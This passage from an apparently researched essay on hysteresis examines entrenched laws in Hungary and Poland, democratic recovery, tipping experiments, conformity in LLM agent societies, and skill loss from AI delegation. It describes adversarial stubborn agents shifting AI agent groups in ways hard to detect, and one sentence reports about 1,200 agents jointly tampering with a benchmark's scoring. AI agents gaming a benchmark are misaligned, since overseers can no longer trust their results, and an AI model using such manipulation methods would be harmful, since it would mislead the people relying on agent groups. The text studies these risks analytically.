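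The provision in the example must also apply to itself, or 51 members could delete it and then repeal the law. A British Act of 2011 failed in almost this way. It required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434, to vote for an early election. In October 2019 only 299 did, but the next day the Commons passed a short bill, which needed only an ordinary majority, to hold the election anyway. Even a ban on repeal may leave another way to remove a provision. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abandons human dignity or democracy, but it also provides for the German people to replace the whole document.

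Vetoes, like unequal voting rules, can make laws harder to repeal than to pass. Poland's Law and Justice party passed its media and court laws with 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house and a friendly president to sign them. The parties that replaced it in 2023 had 248 seats, but overriding a president's veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone attends. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) describe how President Andrzej Duda used the veto, and the Constitutional Tribunal that the party had filled with loyalists, to block the new government's reforms. When Duda's term ended in 2025, voters elected another president backed by Law and Justice, which extended the delay by up to five years.

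In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, passed several hundred "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority of parliament can change. The headline of Molnár (2026), *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, describes the aim as tying the hands of the next ten governments. In 2014 Fidesz won the necessary two-thirds of seats with about 45 per cent of the vote, under an electoral law it had written itself.

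In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, the new government amended the constitution in June to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, so Orbán cannot return to the post. Molnár reports that the government also plans to cut the number of cardinal laws sharply, and the laws on land, the central bank and the state audit office would lose their special status. The barrier was meant to last for ten governments, but after sixteen years the first new government with a two-thirds majority was able to overcome it.

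Tisza also wants a new electoral system that would make it unlikely for any party to win two-thirds of the seats again, according to *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026), from the Slovak news site noviny.sk. With fewer cardinal laws, ordinary majorities could change more. But if two-thirds majorities become rare, whatever Tisza leaves in the constitution, including the rule that keeps Orbán out, will be harder to remove than anything Fidesz put there. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) finds broad public support for reversing the changes of the Orbán years, but also cites analysts who warn of a backlash.

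On their own, these rules make repeal slower and harder. The law gains no new supporters by being in force, and it falls as soon as its opponents have enough votes. This changes if the law helps the party that passed it win the next election, for example by giving it control of broadcasters or constituency boundaries. The party can then use its power to pass laws that give it more power, and whether the regime has a stable state of its own depends on how strong that feedback loop is. In Hungary, the loop could start only after Fidesz won the 2010 election from opposition. It may have helped the party win the next three elections, but it was not strong enough to keep the party in power in 2026.

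### A legal doctrine with a fold

Court-made law can also contain a loop, at least in theory. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a contractual penalty courts will enforce when the penalty is meant to guarantee human oversight of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. A client who buys AI-assisted legal or medical work can't see whether the provider has kept staff who can do this. The provider can show that it has by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, since the promise would be too expensive for a provider without such staff. This works only if a court would enforce the promise.

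Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have enforced such a penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court will count human capability as a legitimate interest only in cases where these promises would really separate good providers from bad ones. They do so only if clients already expect courts to enforce large sums. Expectations about the law then help to determine the law:

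m′ = 1 + λ · F(m)

Here *m* is the payment that clients expect a court to enforce, as a multiple of the actual loss, and *m*′ is the value that expectation moves towards. *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise worth *m* is large enough to separate the providers. λ is the most that courts will add to plain compensation, which Bauer sets at 3 for England.

This gives two stable states. In one, *m* is 4 and the promises work. In the other, *m* is 1, courts award only compensation, and clients learn nothing from the promises. The boundary between them is at 1.77.

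The driver is the multiple that an average case needs for the promise to work, which Bauer puts at 2.13 for England. It rises when AI errors become harder to prove, or when a provider and its checkers rely on the same underlying AI model. If it rises slowly past 3.05, the state with large penalties disappears and *m* falls to 1. To bring large penalties back, the driver would have to fall to 1.66. Better proof alone would not lower it that far, because some errors would have to be provable with complete certainty, which is just outside the range that the model allows.

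A shock can have the same effect. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies. Suppose this leaves providers able to pay only 1.5 times a client's loss. In the model, *m* drops from 4 to 2.51 after one period and falls below 1.77 in the third. If insurers restore full cover after one period, *m* climbs back to 4, but if they restore it after three, *m* keeps falling to 1.

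The proof assistant Lean has checked the core logic, including the irreversibility argument, so any doubts concern the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human capability as a legitimate interest. The value of λ comes from a line of English cases about default interest at four times the normal rate. Bauer chose both λ and the mix of cases to match such sources and did not estimate either statistically. Under other plausible settings, the boundary falls between about 1.6 and 2.2. Under American law, which does not recognise this kind of interest, λ is 0 and there is no fold. Bauer also runs a compliance firm and sells a book based on this line of work.

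The model's most important assumption is that contracts always specify the largest sum the doctrine could ever allow, and that a court grants either all of it or only compensation. Bauer shows that if a recognised clause is worth only the multiple already expected in the market, the boundary disappears and *m* declines to 1 from anywhere within the range of cases. The hysteresis therefore depends on how people draft contracts, which nobody has yet measured for this purpose.

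Even if the model is right, the trap might be easy to escape. A single appeal judgment or an authoritative model contract could lift expectations above 1.77 in one step. Bauer also puts the harm at no more than the cost of drafting contracts that protect the client without a penalty clause. In the terms used for lakes, the trap would be a real second stable state, but a small disturbance would be enough to leave it.

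### How often countries recover from democratic decline

If these mechanisms usually made political change irreversible, countries that became less democratic would seldom recover. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores countries on how democratic they are, has counted how many do. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a "democratic turnaround" as a substantial decline in democracy followed by a substantial recovery. The recovery must come within five years of the end of the decline and be in some way a response to it, as when citizens mobilise or the ruler's mistakes backfire.

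An earlier version of *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) identified 98 turnarounds from democratic decline in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. Of all declines, 48 per cent turned around, as did 70 per cent of those in the last thirty years. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline began. In 93 per cent of turnarounds, the country returned to about its earlier level (a U shape) or rose above it (a J shape), and in the rest it remained substantially lower (an L shape). The journal version calls these episodes "U-turns" and raises the share of declines that turned around to 52 per cent overall and 73 per cent in the last thirty years.

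In the 2024 count, 44 turnarounds started in democracies, and in 39 of them democracy broke down before it returned. Breakdown therefore doesn't make lasting dictatorship inevitable.

But the headline figures also count harsh regimes that became harsher and then relaxed. Bianchi and colleagues point out that 36 of the 68 U-shaped turnarounds began and ended in countries that were not democratic. A V-Dem policy brief gives narrower figures, which are a better starting point for judging a democracy's chances than the headline 73 per cent. Of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 46 per cent ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. In the last thirty years, the share was 42 per cent of all such declines, or 54 per cent of those in which democracy broke down.

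Recoveries may also be short. Bianchi and colleagues examined whether countries that returned to democracy kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994 most did, but since then nearly 90 per cent have not. The only two that did so after 1994, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The exact percentages are doubtful, because the article gives two of the 21 recoveries since 1994 as 10.5 per cent, which would be right for two of 19, but a small correction would not change the conclusion.

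There are three proposed explanations for why democracy is hard to restore. First, loyalists of the old regime remain in courts and ministries, as in Poland and Sri Lanka. Second, new leaders find the old regime's powers useful, as in Zambia, where President Hakainde Hichilema won in 2021 on a promise of democratic reform and later restricted the opposition. Third, conditions for democracy have worsened around the world. In the last two cases, a cause of the democratic decline remains, as when fish are removed from a murky lake but its nutrients are not reduced.

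Improvements in democracy are often reversed too. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries in which democracy was declining in 2025 and 18 in which it was improving. In 20 of the 44, the decline followed a recent improvement and was linked to it. Brazil, Poland and Thailand, the three largest improvers, were all recovering from an earlier decline. Two deep valleys would make so much movement in both directions unlikely. Shallow valleys, or a single valley with a lot of noise, fit better. Some regimes do settle, though, and the report lists Russia and Türkiye as countries where the decline ended because a stable autocracy was in place.

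These counts cannot establish or rule out hysteresis because they track the state, a country's democracy score, but do not measure a driver. Without that measure, they cannot show whether a country recovered because conditions returned to what they had been or because they became much better than before.

Nord and colleagues argue that time makes reversal harder. In Ghana, the government that took power in a coup at the end of 1981 ruled for over a decade, reshaped the institutions and made a return to the earlier situation less and less feasible. That may be true of Ghana, but reversals can also cluster in the early years because fragile regimes fall first. Suppose half of all new autocracies have a 30 per cent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. At first the average chance is 16 per cent. After ten years nearly all the fragile ones have gone, and the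 average among the survivors is about 3 per cent, although no single regime has become harder to remove.

A regime's age may not show how hard it is to undo, as Hungary illustrates. V-Dem ranked Hungary's decline in democracy as the largest of those still under way in 2025 that had not followed a recent improvement. Its score had fallen by 0.45 since 2009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few months later, Orbán's opponents had enough seats to rewrite the constitution. By Bianchi and colleagues' test, nobody will know before 2031 whether the recovery has lasted.

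## Has hysteresis been measured in groups of people or AI agents?

The counts of democratic decline and recovery could not test for hysteresis because they did not measure a driver. In an experiment, researchers set the driver, so they can push a group past a threshold, withdraw the push, and see whether the group goes back by itself. If it doesn't, they can push the other way and compare the two pushes. Experiments on people have covered only part of this test, and the fullest version used AI agents.

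### People who were paid to agree

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then met new partners. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name.

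The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other. In the groups with fewer confederates, only 6 per cent of the ordinary members, on average, were using the new name by the end. In all five groups with more confederates, most members adopted it. In one pair, the group that adopted the name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

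This is good evidence of a forward threshold, but the 25 per cent figure is specific to this game. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, the threshold is higher when people remember more past rounds. The confederates stayed until the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would last without them or what it would take to restore the old one. Since the names were interchangeable, the new one would probably have lasted, and restoring the old one would probably have taken a minority of about the same size. That would be hysteresis with equal pushes in both directions.

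Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020; journal version 2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, came closer. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", mostly of 20 people. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so every society settled on blue. The payoffs then changed for one person after another, until everyone would have earned more if the whole society had chosen green. But anyone whose partner chose a different colour paid a penalty, which was larger when more people were choosing the partner's colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

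The tipping threshold is the share of people who must have switched before switching pays even for someone who expects to have no influence on the others:

f = 0.5 − 0.5 · b/p

Here *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the largest possible penalty. Each of the nine conditions had six societies.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
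| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The last two conditions left the payoffs alone and changed only what people expected of one another. Across the two, nine of 12 societies switched, or ten according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers. The summary also explains why participants who could set the penalty themselves made it too high. Those who still preferred blue began by punishing deviation heavily, and those who wanted green then raised the penalties too, to avoid the cost of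 a messy transition.

Preferences moved only from blue to green, so this experiment had no return path either, but it does show that history mattered. By the end of the baseline condition, almost everyone preferred green, yet every society was still choosing blue. The colours were arbitrary labels, so a new society that preferred green from the start would presumably have settled on green at once. If so, the same preferences can support either colour, as hysteresis requires. Demonstrating hysteresis would also require measuring how far preferences would have to move back before a society that had switched to green returned to blue.

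### A simulation of polarisation

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, raised and lowered partisanship in a computer simulation, an experiment no one can run on a real parliament. The simulation had 100 agents, divided equally between two parties, and each agent had a position on each of ten issues. At each step, one agent compared itself with another, and usually moved towards it if they were similar and away from it if they were not. One setting controlled how much party membership counted in this comparison, and another controlled how intolerant agents were of disagreement.

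At low intolerance (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the parties split sharply once party identity became important enough. They came back together only when its importance had fallen far below that level. At an intolerance of 0.3, they stayed apart even when party identity had no importance.

Macy and colleagues call the second case irreversible, but as with the lake that no cut in nutrients could clear, other interventions could still work. In a further simulation, with both settings at 0.5, they added an eleventh issue on which all the agents initially agreed, to represent a common threat such as a pandemic. If the issue was important enough, it nearly always reversed the polarisation, even when the parties were almost completely divided. Otherwise, the agents often came to disagree about it too.

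The simulation shows that a few simple assumptions are enough to produce hysteresis. Macy and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses and did not fit it to data on any legislature. The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents move away from those they disagree with, since with complete tolerance every encounter would bring agents closer together.

### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

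De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, carried out the whole test on groups of AI agents, with 50 agents per group in the main experiments. They used nine language models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Every agent held one of two opposing opinions, taken from 100 pairs that ranged from open or closed borders to cats or dogs. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

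The state of a group is *m*, the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone holds the second.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved to self-identification if they started evenly split. If only 15 agents held that opinion at the start, some groups ended up on each side. If only 5 did, nearly every group settled on biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups with the same model always moved to renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first. Groups running on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also had only one final state for the gender pair. Whether a second final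 state exists therefore depends on both the model and the question.

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured the chance that a single agent chooses the first opinion at each value of *m*. For almost every model and pair, the results fitted one S-shaped response curve:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. *β* measures conformity, or how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of the others hold the second opinion, this falls to 17 per cent.

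If an answer counts as 1 for the first opinion and −1 for the second, the average answer is 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. The group holds steady when the average answer matches its current opinion:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, with *h* as the external magnetic field. The equation came out of the same line of research as the loops that Ewing traced in iron.

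One can find the thresholds in the same way as for the lake, by solving for the outside condition that would hold the group at a given opinion:

h = artanh(m)/β − m

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The slope of this curve is 1/[*β*(1 − *m*²)] − 1. If *β* is above 1, the slope is negative around *m* = 0 and the curve folds. (*β* is also the greatest loop gain, so this is the same condition as before.) The curve turns where the slope is zero, at *m* = ±√(1 − 1/*β*). Putting the negative value into the formula gives the largest bias towards the first opinion at which a group can still remain with the second:

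h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

At *β* = 2, the square root is 0.71 and its artanh is 0.88, so *h_c* is about 0.27. If the bias in either direction is smaller than this, the group has two lasting states, and the one that goes against the bias is metastable. More conformity raises *h_c*, from 0.14 at *β* = 1.5 to 0.43 at *β* = 3.

By this measure, a metastable state was possible for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 random pairs for each model by starting groups with about 95 per cent of the agents against the bias. The calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed against the bias from those that went back to following it.

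Random variation in the answers would eventually end such a state, but it would take much longer in a larger group. If each answer is an independent draw from the response curve, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group of 25 stays on the disfavoured side for about 900 rounds on average, and a group of 50 stays there for about 47,000, roughly fifty times as long. A round is as many questions as there are agents.

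### When going back is the easier direction

De Marzo and colleagues pressured the groups by adding "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. With the gender pair, they added 35 stubborn supporters of the second opinion to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. With renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn opponents, more than four for every ordinary agent, but the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents were gone.

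To look for both thresholds, they started with 30 stubborn agents on one side, gradually reduced the number to zero, built it up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the steps. In three such cycles with the gender pair, the group switched at different points in the two directions. With the same number of stubborn agents, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been pushing it before. Across all the models, the switching points were close to those the equation predicts from *β* and *h*.

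According to the paper's abstract, a few adversarial agents can "irreversibly shift" a group. The shift is irreversible only in the sense that the group does not go back by itself. The equation shows that reversing the shift can take a smaller push than causing it.

Suppose again that *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, and let *s* be an outside push added to the bias. The group leaves the favoured opinion when *h* + *s* falls below −0.27, so *s* must fall below about −0.37. It returns when *h* + *s* rises above 0.27, so *s* only has to exceed about +0.17. The table shows the share of agents that hold the favoured opinion once the group has settled.

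| Push *s* | Group that started in favour | Group that started against |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 1% | 1% |
| −0.20 | 97% | 1% |
| 0 | 99% | 3% |
| +0.10 | 99% | 6% |
| +0.20 | 99% | 99% |

The difference is just as clear in the number of stubborn agents needed to move the group. Stubborn agents count towards the majority that the others see, so the equation now uses the opinion of the whole group, including them. With these settings, it takes 15 stubborn agents to drive 50 ordinary agents off their favoured opinion and 6 to bring them back.

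This is because the agents' own bias works against the first push and helps the second. In the terms used for the three lakes, ordinary conditions (*s* = 0) lie closer to the threshold for going back. Going back is no easier than the first change if the agents have no bias, and it is harder if the group started on the disfavoured side. For example, a group moved from its disfavoured opinion to its favoured one by a push of 0.17 would need a push of 0.37 to undo the change.

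An adversary would therefore find it harder to tip such a group than a defender would to restore it. But the group stays tipped unless someone notices the change, which is hard to do if the agents still give their usual answers when questioned alone.

### What the agents could not do

The sweeps were fast. At each level of stubborn agents, the program asked only 50 questions before it began measuring and another 25 while it measured. Because each question went to a randomly chosen agent, the first 50 would miss more than a third of the 50 agents on average. When the level of stubborn agents changes this quickly, even a group with a single stable state would lag behind and could trace a loop, as the lake without recycling did.

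But lag probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The values of *β* and *h* come from single answers, which involve no lag, and they predict the switching points well. The change also lasted after the 35 stubborn agents left, which is separate evidence of a second state. Slower sweeps would show how much of the gap is due to lag.

A more serious limit is that the agents had no memory. The prompt contained only a list of names with opinions, without arguments, evidence, or the opinion the agent itself had just held. De Marzo and colleagues also turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to a minimum. This left an agent with little basis for its choice except the majority and its own bias. An agent that remembered its earlier answer, or could check whether a claim was true, might conform less.

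The agents also had only two options and could see everyone's opinion. Real groups of agents can be structured very differently. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while jointly tampering with a benchmark's scoring. No single number like *m* describes what each of those agents knew about the others.

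The S-shaped curve appeared with five different wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500, but the wording changed *β* and *h* enough that some pairs had a second state under one prompt but not another. Larger groups tended to show less bias and at least as much conformity, so they may be easier to trap than groups of 50. Larger models also conformed more than smaller ones from the same family. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show whether this trend has continued.

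The study also defines "misalignment" narrowly. A group is misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split, such as dogs when it would have chosen cats. The study shows that conformity can override a model's usual preference, whether or not that preference was good.

### Conventions among agents that remember

Earlier experiments gave agents a memory. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted the naming game for AI agents. Two agents at a time each chose a name, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they did not. Most groups had 24 agents, which had a memory of their last five encounters and were not told that they belonged to a group. Groups formed shared conventions with all four models tested.

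The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents lacked. When agents running on Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between two names, Q and M, they chose M about 51 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is not statistically different from an even split. By the third encounter they chose M 56 per cent of the time, and the groups tended to settle on it. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss a bias that makes change easier in one direction than the other.

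Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups with everyone agreed on one name and added agents committed to the other. They did this for each name, to measure the threshold in both directions. Overturning the name that a group preferred took a larger minority than overturning the other, which agrees with De Marzo's equation. The minority needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group with one model to 67 per cent with another. With Llama 3.1 70B, agreement on the less popular name collapsed without any committed agents, so those groups had only one stable state.

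This is close to a full test of hysteresis, but the two thresholds come from separate groups, and the committed agents never left. Also, for most of the models, the threshold was defined as the smallest minority that succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded with more time.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team answered that the models treated the game as one against a single partner, and that an agent merely following the textbook strategy would have kept to an established convention instead of giving way to a minority. This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not show that people would behave the same way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network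 Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable".

In a follow-up, Passaro and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the original one, dropped the assumption that any agent can meet any other. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using records from an earlier study of how four models respond to each possible memory. They tested committed minorities in networks of 10,000, again in both directions. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 16 per cent when its members were placed at random, 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones.

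How hard a change is to reverse therefore depends on who controls the well-connected positions afterward. A defender who still held them could restore the old convention with a small minority of agents, while one who had lost them might need ten times as many. But this study did not withdraw its committed agents either, so it measured how groups tip but not whether they stay tipped without those agents.

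Some groups of agents may settle into only one state. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight small models how likely a claim was to be true, and measured how they revised their answers after hearing from another agent. Many of the revisions drifted in one direction regardless of what the other agent had said. In simulations of 10,000 agents, this drift and the wording of the messages largely determined the result, and groups using four of the eight models became confident of false claims.

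Dhayalkar shows mathematically that a steady drift takes a group to the same final state from any starting point. Such a group has no hysteresis, because its history affects only how long it takes to get there. If the drift is toward a false belief, a group persuaded of the truth would return to that belief once the persuasion stopped. A lasting correction would have to change the models or the messages.

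## If people come to depend on AI, does withdrawing it restore what was lost?

The AI agents in De Marzo's experiments kept the same abilities whichever opinion they held, but people who hand work to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. That loss could reinforce itself. Someone who delegates a task gets less practice, becomes worse at it than the AI, and so has more reason to delegate. If this loop is strong enough, taking the AI away might not bring the skill back.

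### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this loop into a model. If everyone delegates to the same extent, it reads

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

*H* is people's competence without AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). *D* is the share of tasks they delegate, and *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. In the first equation, people learn at rate *α* from the tasks they still do and forget at rate *β* in proportion to the tasks they delegate. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*γ* sets how strongly they respond) and when others delegate too (*δ* is the social pressure).

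If *K* is below 1, there are two stable states. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or have no capability and delegate everything. The skilled state disappears when *K* reaches 1, but the dependent state is stable at every value of *K*. Making the AI worse therefore never restores the skill, just as no cut in nutrients clears the lake with *b* = 0.6. The skill can return only if people stop delegating, for instance because a government switches the AI off.

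In this model, a temporary ban can have a lasting effect only when *K* is below 1, and it must continue until people are roughly as good as the AI. If it ends while they are still clearly worse, delegation starts to grow again.

### How slow is recovery?

The small number *ε* stands for what people can still learn, through education or training, when they have no capability left. If *ε* is 0 and *H* reaches 0, learning stops for good, so total loss is an absorbing state. If *ε* is 0.01, people can recover once they stop delegating. With *α* at 0.05, Park and colleagues estimate that regaining half of full capability takes about 2,000 time units, and they call the loss practically irreversible.

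The paper's equation gives a much shorter time than 2,000 units. With no delegation, *H* climbs from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(*αε*), the time a full recovery would take if people kept learning at their initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as capability returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches a start from 1 per cent capability instead of zero.

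Recovery time is also not very sensitive to *ε*, as long as *ε* isn't exactly zero. Cutting *ε* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the recovery time from 92 to 138 units, and cutting it to 0.0001 raises the time to 184.

Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their baseline settings do not support this. If one time unit is a month and *β* is 0.03, ten years of delegating everything reduces capability from 100 to about 3 per cent. If people then stop delegating, they regain half of full capability in about five and a half years and 90 per cent in about nine, which is a long time for a hospital to wait but no longer than the loss took.

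### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps to find out how good an AI must be to cause a collapse, with 50 runs at each of 50 values of *K*. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where the curve is steepest, and explain that random variation tips people into dependence before *K* reaches 1.

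The starting point matters at least as much as the random variation. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10 per cent of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 was already more capable than they were. Without randomness, and if people can delegate every task, the two equations give a threshold of about 0.75 for this starting point. For people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent, the threshold is about 0.95. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on how skilled people are when the AI arrives.

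Park and colleagues estimate *K* for real systems by dividing each system's scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and later models scored 0.94 to 0.96. On the American medical licensing exam alone, GPT-4 reached the cap of 1. Exam scores are probably a poor measure of *K*, because a true value of 1 would mean that medicine has had no stable skilled state since early 2023. Park and colleagues themselves call their values upper bounds.

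### What the mathematics scores can show

The main empirical test uses PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explained 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters, and beat simpler curves with 16 or 30 parameters.

This fit used only the first equation, with each country's internet adoption in place of *D*. It left out the second equation, and with it the feedback from lost skill to delegation. The first equation alone allows only one stable level of capability for each level of delegation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a fold or a threshold.

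The comparison of parameters is also less favourable than it looks. The first equation does not explain why Finland started far above Indonesia, so each country's first score presumably served as its starting point, whereas the simpler curves had to count those starting levels as parameters. Much of the variation is between countries whose ranking changed little, so a forecast that no score would change would probably do well too.

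Internet adoption is a poor proxy for delegation. If 90 per cent of people are online, the fitted rates imply that mathematical capability will eventually fall below 1 per cent of its maximum, which few people would believe. Pupils took the last of these tests before ChatGPT came out, so the scores provide almost no evidence about generative AI. Changes in curricula and populations may also have lowered the scores, and the pandemic may have affected the last round. Park and colleagues point out that scores were already falling before the pandemic, but accept that they cannot establish a cause.

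Park and colleagues also estimated forgetting rates for school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. Each estimate fits one unknown rate to one observed decline, so the fit has no degrees of freedom and could not have failed. Some of the declines are also rough conversions. For example, the researchers took a finding that 38 per cent of airline pilots failed certain simulator tasks and treated it as a 38 per cent loss of capability over an assumed 240 months. They concede that the evidence bears on the rates and not on the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

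### When rebuilding needs something to build on

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a broader ability, the capacity to diagnose unfamiliar problems, try alternatives and change course. This capacity, *z*, grows through exploratory work and decays through routine:

dz/dt = ηs · z^γ · (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here *s* is the amount of exploratory work people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. AI that just supplies answers lowers *s*, while AI that helps people explore raises it. *η* and *ρ* are the rates of growth and decay.

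The fold comes from the exponent *γ*, which Battu assumes is greater than 1, so an hour of practice does disproportionately less for someone with little capacity left. The argument for this is that rebuilding a weak skill takes mentors, routines and institutional memory, which may have disappeared along with the skill. If *γ* were 1, any remaining capacity would grow back once people did enough exploratory work, as it does in Park's first equation.

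In Battu's example, *s* is 0.85 without AI, capacity settles at 0.95, and the boundary between recovery and collapse is at about 0.05. Full use of AI lowers *s* to 0.25, and capacity declines towards zero. If the AI is withdrawn while capacity is above 0.05, capacity recovers without further help. People would therefore have to lose about 95 per cent of their capacity before withdrawing AI failed to restore it. But if their work had been fairly routine before AI, with *s* at 0.55, the boundary would be at 0.29 and the highest sustainable capacity would be only 0.71. Jobs that involved little exploration even before AI may therefore be most at risk of a lasting loss.

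Such a loss could be hard to notice. In Battu's model, capacity plays the same role as random disturbances in Kramers' formula. It helps people leave a routine that no longer suits them. For a barrier of moderate height, reducing capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 can make them take about 40 times as long to leave, although they may do familiar tasks as well as ever. Battu did not calibrate any of these numbers to data.

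### When other people's skill sets the price of working alone

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that relearning is always possible. Each person works either alone or with AI. Skill rises towards 1 for those who work alone and falls towards a minimum, here 0, for those who use AI. The benefit of working alone depends on skill. Using AI brings a benefit *b*, reduced by up to 0.25 as the share of people using it grows, because AI-assisted work becomes less original. People tend to copy whoever is doing better.

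In the simplest version, everyone has the average skill. When hardly anyone uses AI, skill is near 1, so AI becomes attractive only when *b* is close to 1. When nearly everyone uses it, skill is near 0, so AI remains attractive until *b* is close to 0.25. Adding a little random switching changes the thresholds to 0.925 and 0.325. If *b* rises from 0.5 to 1 and then returns to 0.5, most people keep using AI.

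But people who still work alone stay in practice, so their skill does not fall with the average. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill, the gap between the thresholds shrank. If skills adapt about as fast as people change their way of working, the thresholds are 0.96 and 0.79, and a return to 0.5 is now enough to reverse the change. With these settings, hysteresis disappears if people typically keep to one way of working for about four times the half-life of an unpractised skill.

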